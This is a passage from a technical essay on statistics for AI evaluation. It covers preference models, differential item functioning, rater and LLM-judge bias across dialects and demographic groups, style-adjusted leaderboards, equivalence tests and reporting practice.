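| 80% group 1 | 59.8% | 55.0% |
| 20% group 1 | 52.4% | 47.5% |
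| Group 2 only | 50.0% | 45.0% |

In the last column, a panel that is 80% group 1 ranks the longer answer first, while a panel that is 20% group 1 ranks the shorter one first. The order changes when group 1 makes up about 40% of the panel. More votes from the same panel would make its ranking more precise, but the ranking would still apply only to that panel.

### Testing for a difference between groups

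The likelihood-ratio test used for single items can also check whether two groups have different tastes. Suppose each group casts 400 votes on pairs of equally good answers that differ by the same amount in length. Group 1 chooses the longer answer 249 times and group 2 chooses it 200 times. Giving each group its own β raises the log-likelihood by 6.1, so the test statistic is 12.2 (p ≈ 0.0005).

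However, votes by the same person are correlated, as are results from one developer's models. If each person cast 20 votes with a correlation of 0.1, the 800 votes would carry about as much information as 276 independent ones, and p would rise to 0.04. Including a term for each rater's taste in the statistical model accounts for this correlation.

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know which characteristics divide the raters. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, propose Bradley-Terry trees for this problem. The method has four steps:

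1. Fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the raters.
2. For each background variable, such as age or education, test whether the estimates change with it.
3. Split the raters on the variable with the strongest evidence of change, at the point where two separate models fit best.
4. Repeat within each part until no test is significant.

A tree could show, for example, that rankings change at age 52, but only among women. The software's web page, *Recursive Partitioning Based on Psychometric Models*, lists Rasch trees, a method for detecting DIF, as an application of the same algorithm. But a split doesn't explain why the groups disagree. Each final group also needs enough votes on every model, which is a serious limitation when a leaderboard has a hundred models.

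### A large study with group terms

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested directly for group effects. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of five questions.

The statistical model gives each language model an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. The advantage of model i over model j is

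η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j)/√3

where u_i is the sum of model i's adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. (The log-odds of a win against a loss are 2η here, because of how the formula handles ties.) Partial pooling shrinks adjustments that have little evidence behind them.

Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

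These are group-by-answer effects, not just different averages. Ranks can exaggerate them, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a small change in score could move one of them several places. The statistical model has no term for individual participants, some of whom took part more than once, so its intervals may be too narrow.

Older participants declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for the youngest. The formula uses the same tie rate for every age group, so the extra ties make older people's preferences look slightly weaker than they are. Ties are a much bigger problem for the question on trust, ethics and safety, where they made up 65% of comparisons. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences in safety. An evaluator who wants to know whether groups disagree about safety would need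 prompts that bring out these differences.

Once a model has group terms, the evaluator can correct for the makeup of the panel. Petrova and colleagues weighted each group's adjustment by its share of the census population. In the invented example with equally good answers, if the population were split evenly between the groups, the longer answer would get about 56% of the vote after this correction, whichever panel had voted. The correction works only for characteristics that the evaluator recorded, and only if the participants resemble other members of their groups.

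#### Separate rankings are mostly noise in small groups

Many analyses fit a separate ranking for each group. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) did this by age for marketing ideas and found that rankings were broadly consistent between the ages of 25 and 64. The largest shifts were in groups with fewer than 200 evaluations, such as people aged 65 to 74, who gave 97. *Creativity Benchmark* warns that these shifts may be due to chance.

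*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, but 0.43 with Elo, a rating method from chess that updates scores gradually. The paper presents the low Bradley-Terry correlation as evidence of individual preferences, but the large difference between methods makes sparse data a likely explanation. In an unpenalized Bradley-Terry fit, a model that wins its only comparison gets an infinitely high score.

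### When groups ask about different things

When participants choose their own topics, two groups with identical tastes can rank the models differently because they ask about different things. Suppose model X beats model Y 65% of the time on travel questions and 40% of the time on programming questions, whoever is voting. If 70% of older people's questions are about travel and the rest are about programming, they prefer X 57.5% of the time. If younger people have the opposite mix, they prefer X only 47.5% of the time.

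This could explain part of the age effect that Petrova and colleagues found, since their participants chose their own topics and the model has no terms for topic.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, measured how much topics differ between groups. Their dataset contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. After controlling for conversation type, which participants had to choose, 11% of the links between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

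The rankings also differed by region. Llama-7b fell seven places when Kirk and colleagues used only participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven places when they used only participants in Africa. To reduce differences in context, they used opening prompts from people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. This balances how controversial the conversations were meant to be, but not their topics. The subsample comparisons don't include group-by-model interaction terms, so they don't test whether the regions have different tastes. Random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings, so large shifts in small regional samples are unsurprising.

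Some participants happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed between individuals when the prompt was the same, so topic doesn't explain all the disagreement.

#### Choosing a model on behalf of others

PRISM also examines the effects of letting one panel choose a model for everyone. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels from their American and British samples, let each panel select the model it rated highest, and measured how much other people liked the choice.

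Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that others rated poorly. In the American sample, all-male panels made worse choices for the whole population than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to make better choices than mixed panels for the whole population but worse choices for people who were not white, a loss that an average over everyone would have hidden.

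The panels chose by average rating on a scale from 1 to 100, so differences in rater severity did not cancel out. The typical participant had rated only 14 of the 21 models, and a generous rater would raise the averages of those 14. In a panel of ten, this could easily change the winner. Repeating the experiment with comparisons within each person's ratings would show how much of the small panels' disadvantage comes from severity.

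### Giving everyone the same answers

The simplest way to separate the effects of group and topic is to have all groups judge the same answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this in a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a shared set of 60 and chose between four answers, translated where necessary. Preferences varied widely within every country, for example between answers expressing religious or traditional values and answers expressing secular ones.

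The same researchers released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt. Participants wrote their own prompts in later turns, so only the shared opening prompts avoid the problem of topic choice.

Ten people are too few to compare groups on a single prompt. With five people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 logits. An evaluator can instead pool many prompts to estimate each group's overall preference for a feature. The shared prompts include at least 25,820 choices. If two groups each made half of them, and a fifth of the choices were between answers that differed on the feature, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 0.06 logits. Repeated votes by the same people would raise it somewhat. The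 paper's main analyses describe how preferences vary and don't estimate these group preferences, but the data could support such estimates.

To estimate β_g, the two answers also have to differ on the feature. In the extended model, β_g multiplies x_A − x_B, so if both answers are secular, a group's preference for religious answers has no effect on its votes. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Four times as many informative sets would roughly halve the standard error of β_g. A finding of "no group difference" on an older dataset may therefore be due only to its answers being too similar.

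### Leaderboards that adjust for style

Leaderboards have mostly tried to remove the effects of taste instead of measuring who has which taste. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry model. They measured length by

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

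The difference in length is divided by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) counts for 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Length had the largest effect of the style features. After adjusting for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

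Adjusting for style can make a ranking depend less on who voted. In the invented example, the estimated preference for longer answers would be about 0.4 logits for a panel with 80% of its members from group 1 and about 0.1 for a panel with 20%. Subtracting each panel's estimate gives the two equally good answers the same score in both cases. This works only if each model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than its rivals'. If one model always writes more, analysts can't use the votes to separate the effect of its quality from the effect of its length.

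A longer answer may also be better because it is more complete, in which case adjusting for length removes real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for evidence on this in the Compar:IA votes by adjusting the rankings for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Of 116 models, 36 moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. The individual effects were small. For example, an answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied would win about 54% of the time against an otherwise equal one. The adjusted rankings did not clearly match external tests of capability better than the unadjusted ones, so the researchers recommend publishing both.

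Voters may also reward qualities that a safety evaluator would not. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find features that distinguish the answers in seven preference datasets, then estimated their effects after controlling for length. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on Arena, whereas complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. These are average preferences in datasets with different raters, prompts and answers, so the contrast can't show which kind of person dislikes refusals. Movva and colleagues also estimated the preferences of individual annotators in Community Alignment, which improved predictions of those annotators' other choices, but this is evidence of differences between individuals rather than demographic groups.

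None of these style adjustments lets the effect of style differ between groups. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) comes close to having the necessary data, since it reports users' ages, education and continents. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. But Scale AI estimates a single effect of length for all its users, 58% of whom are under 35 and 89% of whom have a college degree. If older users care less about length, this estimate overcorrects their votes.

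Petrova and colleagues, by contrast, include terms for age but not for style, so their results can't show whether younger people prefer Magistral for its content or for how it presents an answer.

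## Deciding whether a flagged difference is bias

Item tests, rater models and paired texts can all show that ratings change with the group. Whether the change is bias depends on what the evaluation is supposed to measure, and on assumptions that can't be tested with the ratings.

### A shift that every item shares

If every item is c logits harder for one group, the responses look exactly as they would if the items were fair and the group's latent trait were lower by c:

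θ − (b + c) = (θ − c) − b

For this reason, *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls DIF detection without known anchors "ill-posed" unless the analyst adds assumptions.

Suppose a developer rewrites ten prompts in African American English, and clumsy rewriting alone makes each one 0.5 logits harder. A DIF test would flag none of them, and the model would appear 0.5 logits less safe in African American English.

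Now suppose the rewriting makes five of the ten prompts 0.8 logits harder and leaves the other five unchanged. The responses show that the two sets moved apart, but not which set moved. All of these descriptions fit equally well:

| Assumption | Shift in the five damaged prompts | Shift in the five sound prompts | Estimated change in the model's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sound prompts did not shift | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
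| The shifts average zero | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| The damaged prompts did not shift | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

An evaluator who centers the shifts on their average gets the second row. With enough data, all ten shifts are significant, so the sound prompts look biased too. An evaluator who judges by size instead would call all ten negligible, because 0.4 is just below the 0.43-logit boundary for intermediate DIF, and would miss five shifts that are actually large. The minimum-L1 condition doesn't distinguish between the rows, since the absolute shifts add up to 4 logits in each.

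A badly chosen anchor has a similar effect. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items are sound and the other two are easier for the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. Using the 0.8-logit item as the anchor makes the three sound items seem 0.8 logits harder for the focal group and raises the group's estimated trait by 0.8, without changing the model's fit to the data.

If a judge is c logits stricter on all dialect text, its ratings look the same as if the answers in dialect were c logits less safe, because θ − (α + c) = (θ − c) − α, where θ is an answer's safety and α is the judge's severity. Adding judges shows only how they differ from each other, so a dialect penalty they all share still lowers the estimated safety of the answers.

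Shared biases are a realistic concern for language-model judges, as Sachdeva and Boudol found when they compared nine such judges with people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that using several judges, checking their agreement and reversing the order of answers don't remove a bias that all the judges share. In that study, the judges' ratings of a model's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

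Having a judge choose between two answers doesn't avoid the problem, since the longer answers it prefers may really be better. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a correction based only on such choices reflects an assumption built into the statistical model, and whether it works depends on how closely the answers' quality is related to their length.

### Information from outside the ratings

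An evaluator can choose anchors without using the responses. For example, a prompt that consists almost entirely of computer code could be an anchor, because rewriting its one sentence of instructions in another dialect probably changes little. This approach assumes that the anchors work the same way in both dialects. If one of four equally weighted anchors is instead 0.8 logits harder in African American English, the estimate of the model's safety in that dialect will be 0.2 logits too low.

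A set of human-labeled answers used to correct a judge is also an anchor. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that existing corrections fail undetected if the people who built the set share the judges' biases. The paper proposes a way to estimate this shared bias, but every real panel of judges tested so far has failed the preliminary check for using it.

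Paired texts can reveal a shift common to all items, provided the rewriting left the content unchanged. Even then, a difference within a pair shows only that a judge is inconsistent. If a judge approves 73% of answers in Standard American English and 50% of the same answers in African American English, it could be too lenient on the Standard American English versions or too strict on the African American English ones.

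Expert or community review can sometimes identify the cause of a difference. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, DIF analyses flagged 12 of 107 items during test development, and a fairness committee recommended removing only six. Relying on review assumes that reviewers can recognize the cause and don't share the bias. Maeda and Lu note that the source of DIF is often hard to identify, and reviewers who know which group did worse can easily invent an explanation.

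A blind review would be more convincing. The evaluator could mix flagged and unflagged prompts, hide the results, and ask speakers of the dialect which version of each prompt they expect to be harder. If they correctly pick the harder version for 15 of 20 flagged prompts, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.02). Response times may also suggest where to look, but Wallin and Huang caution that if a gap shrinks among people who took the same time, that doesn't prove speed caused the gap.

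An evaluator can measure some harms without raters. Suppose a set of prompts asks a model for programs that could damage a computer, and raters judge 22% of the answers unsafe when the prompts are in Standard American English and 30% when they are in African American English. The evaluator can run the programs on an isolated machine. If 22% cause damage in each dialect, the raters applied a stricter standard to the answers to African American English prompts. The model is less safe in African American English if the programs cause damage at the same rates the raters reported, 22% and 30%.

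Checking a flagged difference against an outside outcome works only if the outcome captures the harm and its errors are independent of the evaluation's. No such outcome exists for whether an insult is hateful, and counts of user complaints could be biased because some groups complain more. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* gives an example of misleading confirmation. Language-model judges' ratings of how models behaved agreed with the models' descriptions of themselves, which seemed to validate both, but human ratings of the same behavior did not agree with those descriptions.

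Since these remedies can fail for different reasons, agreement between two of them is usually more convincing than a larger sample for one.

### Differences in a trait the test should measure

An item can show real DIF without being unfair. Suppose a safety benchmark has 90 direct requests for harmful help and ten messages from people in a mental health crisis. Two developers' models are equally safe on the direct requests, but the second developer's models are 0.8 logits worse at handling a crisis. Averaged over all 100 items, that gap is 0.08 logits. When the models are matched on the whole test, the crisis messages therefore appear 0.72 logits harder for the second developer's models, and the direct requests appear 0.08 logits easier.

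A DIF test would flag only the crisis messages, which stand out because there are so few of them. If the evaluator removed them, the benchmark would no longer detect that one developer's models respond badly to people in crisis.

Maeda and Lu suspect that something similar happens in school tests. They trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of questions and found that many of the influential words, such as "summarize", came from parts of the subject that the tests are meant to cover. Female students may write better than male students with the same total score, and the writing questions would then show DIF because they are a minority of the test. The method finds associations, so deleting a word might not remove the DIF.

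The same question applies to safety benchmarks. Even after Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts from HarmBench, a model with separate traits for direct requests and requests inside a longer scenario predicted new responses slightly better than a model with a single trait (a log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293). An evaluator has to decide whether resisting a misleading scenario is part of "safety" before treating DIF on the scenario prompts as a defect.

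*Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research* (Hagquist and Andrich, 2017) shows how much such a decision can change a comparison. Hagquist and Andrich analyzed reports of eight health complaints by 11,068 Swedish ninth-graders. Five complaints initially showed DIF between boys and girls. They split the complaint with the largest DIF into separate items for each gender, retested, and repeated the process.

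The apparent DIF in backache and sleeping difficulties disappeared, so it was an artifact of DIF in other complaints. Irritability showed DIF only after three other complaints were split. Splitting four complaints reduced the estimated gap between boys and girls from 0.578 to 0.359 logits.

One of the four flagged items was stomach ache, perhaps because some girls were reporting menstrual pain. Hagquist and Andrich explain that splitting this item is justified only if menstrual pain is irrelevant to the idea of psychosomatic problems, and the responses can't show whether it is. The case for splitting "feeling low" is stronger if, as they suggest, girls are simply more willing to admit to it.

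The smaller gap also depends on the four unsplit complaints being sound. Half the complaints moved relative to the other half, as in the example with ten prompts. If the four split complaints were the sound ones instead, the gap would be about 0.8 logits.

Content experts can also reasonably disagree about what a construct includes. According to *State of the psychometric methods*, women were more likely than equally depressed men to report crying, and experts recommended setting the crying questions aside. Someone who considers crying a central symptom of depression could defend keeping them.

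### When groups of raters have different standards

If members of a targeted group flag a comment more often than other raters, an evaluator could treat the gap as bias to remove or as knowledge to use. Sachdeva and colleagues reject the term "annotator bias" because it suggests a correct rating exists. They use "sensitivity" instead, and consider it desirable when it protects marginalized people. In their view, majority raters lack experience that the targeted group has, so they should be trained to rate more like that group. Targeted people would then not have to label all the abuse aimed at them.

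Testing researchers usually take the opposite view. *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments* describes differences in how raters award scores as irrelevant to the construct and a threat to validity. To subtract those differences, an evaluator must assume that one threshold is correct for everyone. In practice, that threshold is often the panel's average, so it depends on whom the evaluator recruited.

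Suppose 20 raters from the targeted group and 80 others judge a comment. In the targeted group, 70% call it hateful, compared with 40% of the others. The score depends on how the evaluator treats the gap:

| Treatment of the gap | Share who call the comment hateful | Flagged if the threshold is 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it and use the panel's average standard | 46% | No |
| Give the two groups equal weight | 55% | Yes |
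| Treat the targeted group's judgement as knowledge | 70% | Yes |
| Treat it as a disagreement about standards | 40% and 70%, reported separately | Depends on the group |

Sachdeva and colleagues discuss giving more weight to less represented groups, as well as training models on severity-adjusted scores. These options can produce different labels for the same comment, so the evaluator should choose between them before seeing which comments each would flag.

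Both positions face good objections. Sachdeva and colleagues say that some sensitivity is unwarranted, and they reject any that supports white supremacy. But white raters in their corpus also flagged comments about their own group more readily, and the statistical model treats that result the same way as the result for Black raters. Distinguishing the two requires an ethical argument, which the ratings can neither support nor refute. On the other hand, an evaluator who removes the gap may discard the judgements of the only people who understood the comment.

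Knowledge can also lead people to flag less. Sachdeva and colleagues mention reclaimed slurs, which outsiders may mistake for hate speech. If members of the group recognize the friendly use, they should flag such comments less often than outsiders do.

To test whether a gap comes from differences in knowledge, the evaluator could explain a coded phrase to half of the raters outside the targeted group. If their ratings move toward the targeted group's, and their ratings of unrelated comments don't change, missing knowledge probably explains part of the gap. Explaining a harmless phrase in the same way would help check whether raters are just responding to being given an explanation.

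Whether to adjust for rater severity also depends on the construct. Adjusting makes sense if raters are judging whether instructions for a weapon would work, because their identity should not affect the answer. But if they are judging whether a comment demeans a group, the reactions of that group's members are part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

### Choosing what to do

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | Harm if it is wrong |
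|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the item | Speakers find a changed meaning or unnatural wording, and the shift shrinks when new raters or models see the revision | The new wording hides a real weakness in the model |
| Remove the item | Reviewers agree that the cause is irrelevant to the construct and that they can't repair the item | The test no longer covers that kind of harm, and the comparison between groups may change |
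| Calibrate the rater or judge | Paired texts or independent outcomes show a stable error that is similar for all the models or groups compared | The correction erases a real difference or creates a false one |
| Report results by group | The difference reflects a relevant second trait or a lasting disagreement about standards | Readers mistake a measurement error, or noise in a small group, for a real difference |
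| Keep the item or rating unchanged | The shift is demonstrably too small to matter, or its cause belongs to the construct | A real bias stays in the score |

Removing items can make a significant group difference appear or disappear, and neither the full nor the shortened version is automatically the fair one. In *An Investigation of Differential Item Functioning*, 676 nurses and 138 physicians answered a questionnaire about infection control. Their knowledge scores did not differ significantly at first (p = 0.890), but they did after the researchers removed one flagged question (p < 0.001). Nurses initially scored significantly higher on attitudes, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed two questions (p = 0.375).

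Splitting an item by group, as Hagquist and Andrich did, keeps more information about the people within each group than deleting the item, but a split item no longer contributes to the comparison between groups. Before doing either, the evaluator should check whether the DIF is artificial, as it was in *A Rasch analysis of the Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)*. The curve that the statistical model assumes for each item can also create DIF. Wallin and Huang describe an analysis of an international school assessment in which using more flexible curves reduced some of the DIF.

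Using a single calibration is risky when the judge makes different errors for the things being compared. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that sharing one calibration across several models can reverse their ranking and make the wrong result look precise.

The same can happen with dialects. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are safe in Standard American English and 75% in African American English. The judge passes 90% of safe answers in both dialects, but it passes 20% of unsafe answers in Standard American English and 40% in African American English. The measured pass rates are then 76% and 77.5%. If the evaluator calibrates the judge on Standard American English and applies the same correction to both dialects, the estimates become 80% and 82.1%, which increases the false advantage of African American English. Calibrating each dialect separately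 would recover the true 80% and 75%.

The evaluator should also look at how the shifts add up. If each of ten items is 0.2 logits harder for one group, every shift is negligible by the usual standard, but the expected total falls by half an item out of ten for a model with a 50% chance of passing each item. Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the total, but as Wallin and Huang point out, this does not make the individual items acceptable. For example, an unfair prompt about suicide still matters even if an unrelated prompt is unfair in the other direction.

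### When a test finds nothing

A DIF test may find nothing because there is no DIF or because there are too few raters or models to detect it. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) describes a way to distinguish these cases. The evaluator sets the smallest shift that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a shift that large. Casabianca and Lewis (2018) apply this idea to DIF in *Statistical Equivalence Testing Approaches for Mantel–Haenszel DIF Analysis*. With their test, the evaluator keeps an item only if there is evidence that its DIF is small, rather than keeping it by default unless there is evidence of DIF.

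A simple version uses a 90% confidence interval. If the whole interval lies between −0.43 and 0.43 logits, the evaluator can conclude at the 5% level that the DIF is smaller than the intermediate class. Suppose two conversations both have an estimated shift of 0.10:

| Standard error | 90% interval | Significant DIF? | Demonstrably small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | −0.29 to 0.49 | No | No |
| 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.30 | No | Yes |

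An ordinary test would pass both, although only the second has enough data to support that decision. The first standard error comes from the worked Mantel-Haenszel example with 374 raters. An 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true shift is zero requires a standard error of about 0.15, or about 1,000 raters with the same flagging rates.

Model benchmarks fall far short of this. Stewart and colleagues compared closed models with more open ones and flagged no items. But the standard error for an item with average pass rates would be about 0.5 logits, even before matching reduces precision. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.43 can't show equivalence when the standard error is above 0.26, whatever the estimate is. The absence of flags is therefore little evidence that the items work the same way for both groups.

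Equivalence tests, like other DIF tests, miss a shift shared by every prompt. If all ten prompts became 0.5 logits harder, they would all pass with enough data, because none shifted relative to the rest.

### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about bias only if the report gives the assumptions behind it. It should include:

- the construct, and any second traits that the evaluator considers part of it;
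- the number of examinees and raters in each group, before and after quality checks;
- the anchors or matching score, and the reason for trusting them;
- the estimated shift and standard error for every item, including those that were not significant;
- the smallest shift that would matter, and how many items the data show to be below it;
- who reviewed the flagged items, what they knew about the results, and what they concluded;
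- the scores before and after each removal, rewrite or calibration;
- whose standard the final ratings represent, with results by rater group where the groups are large enough.

*Psychometric properties and reference values of nine PROMIS parent-proxy measures*, a study of children's health questionnaires, is a useful example of how to report the removal of items. When an item showed DIF, the researchers calculated scores with and without it. They reported the average and largest changes in score, the share of children whose score changed by at least one point, and the effect on reliability.

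When plausible assumptions lead to different conclusions, Wallin and Huang recommend reporting this instead of choosing the version that fits best. For the ten prompts, five of which became harder, the evaluator could write: "The model is between 0 and 0.8 logits less safe in African American English, depending on which five prompts kept their original difficulty."
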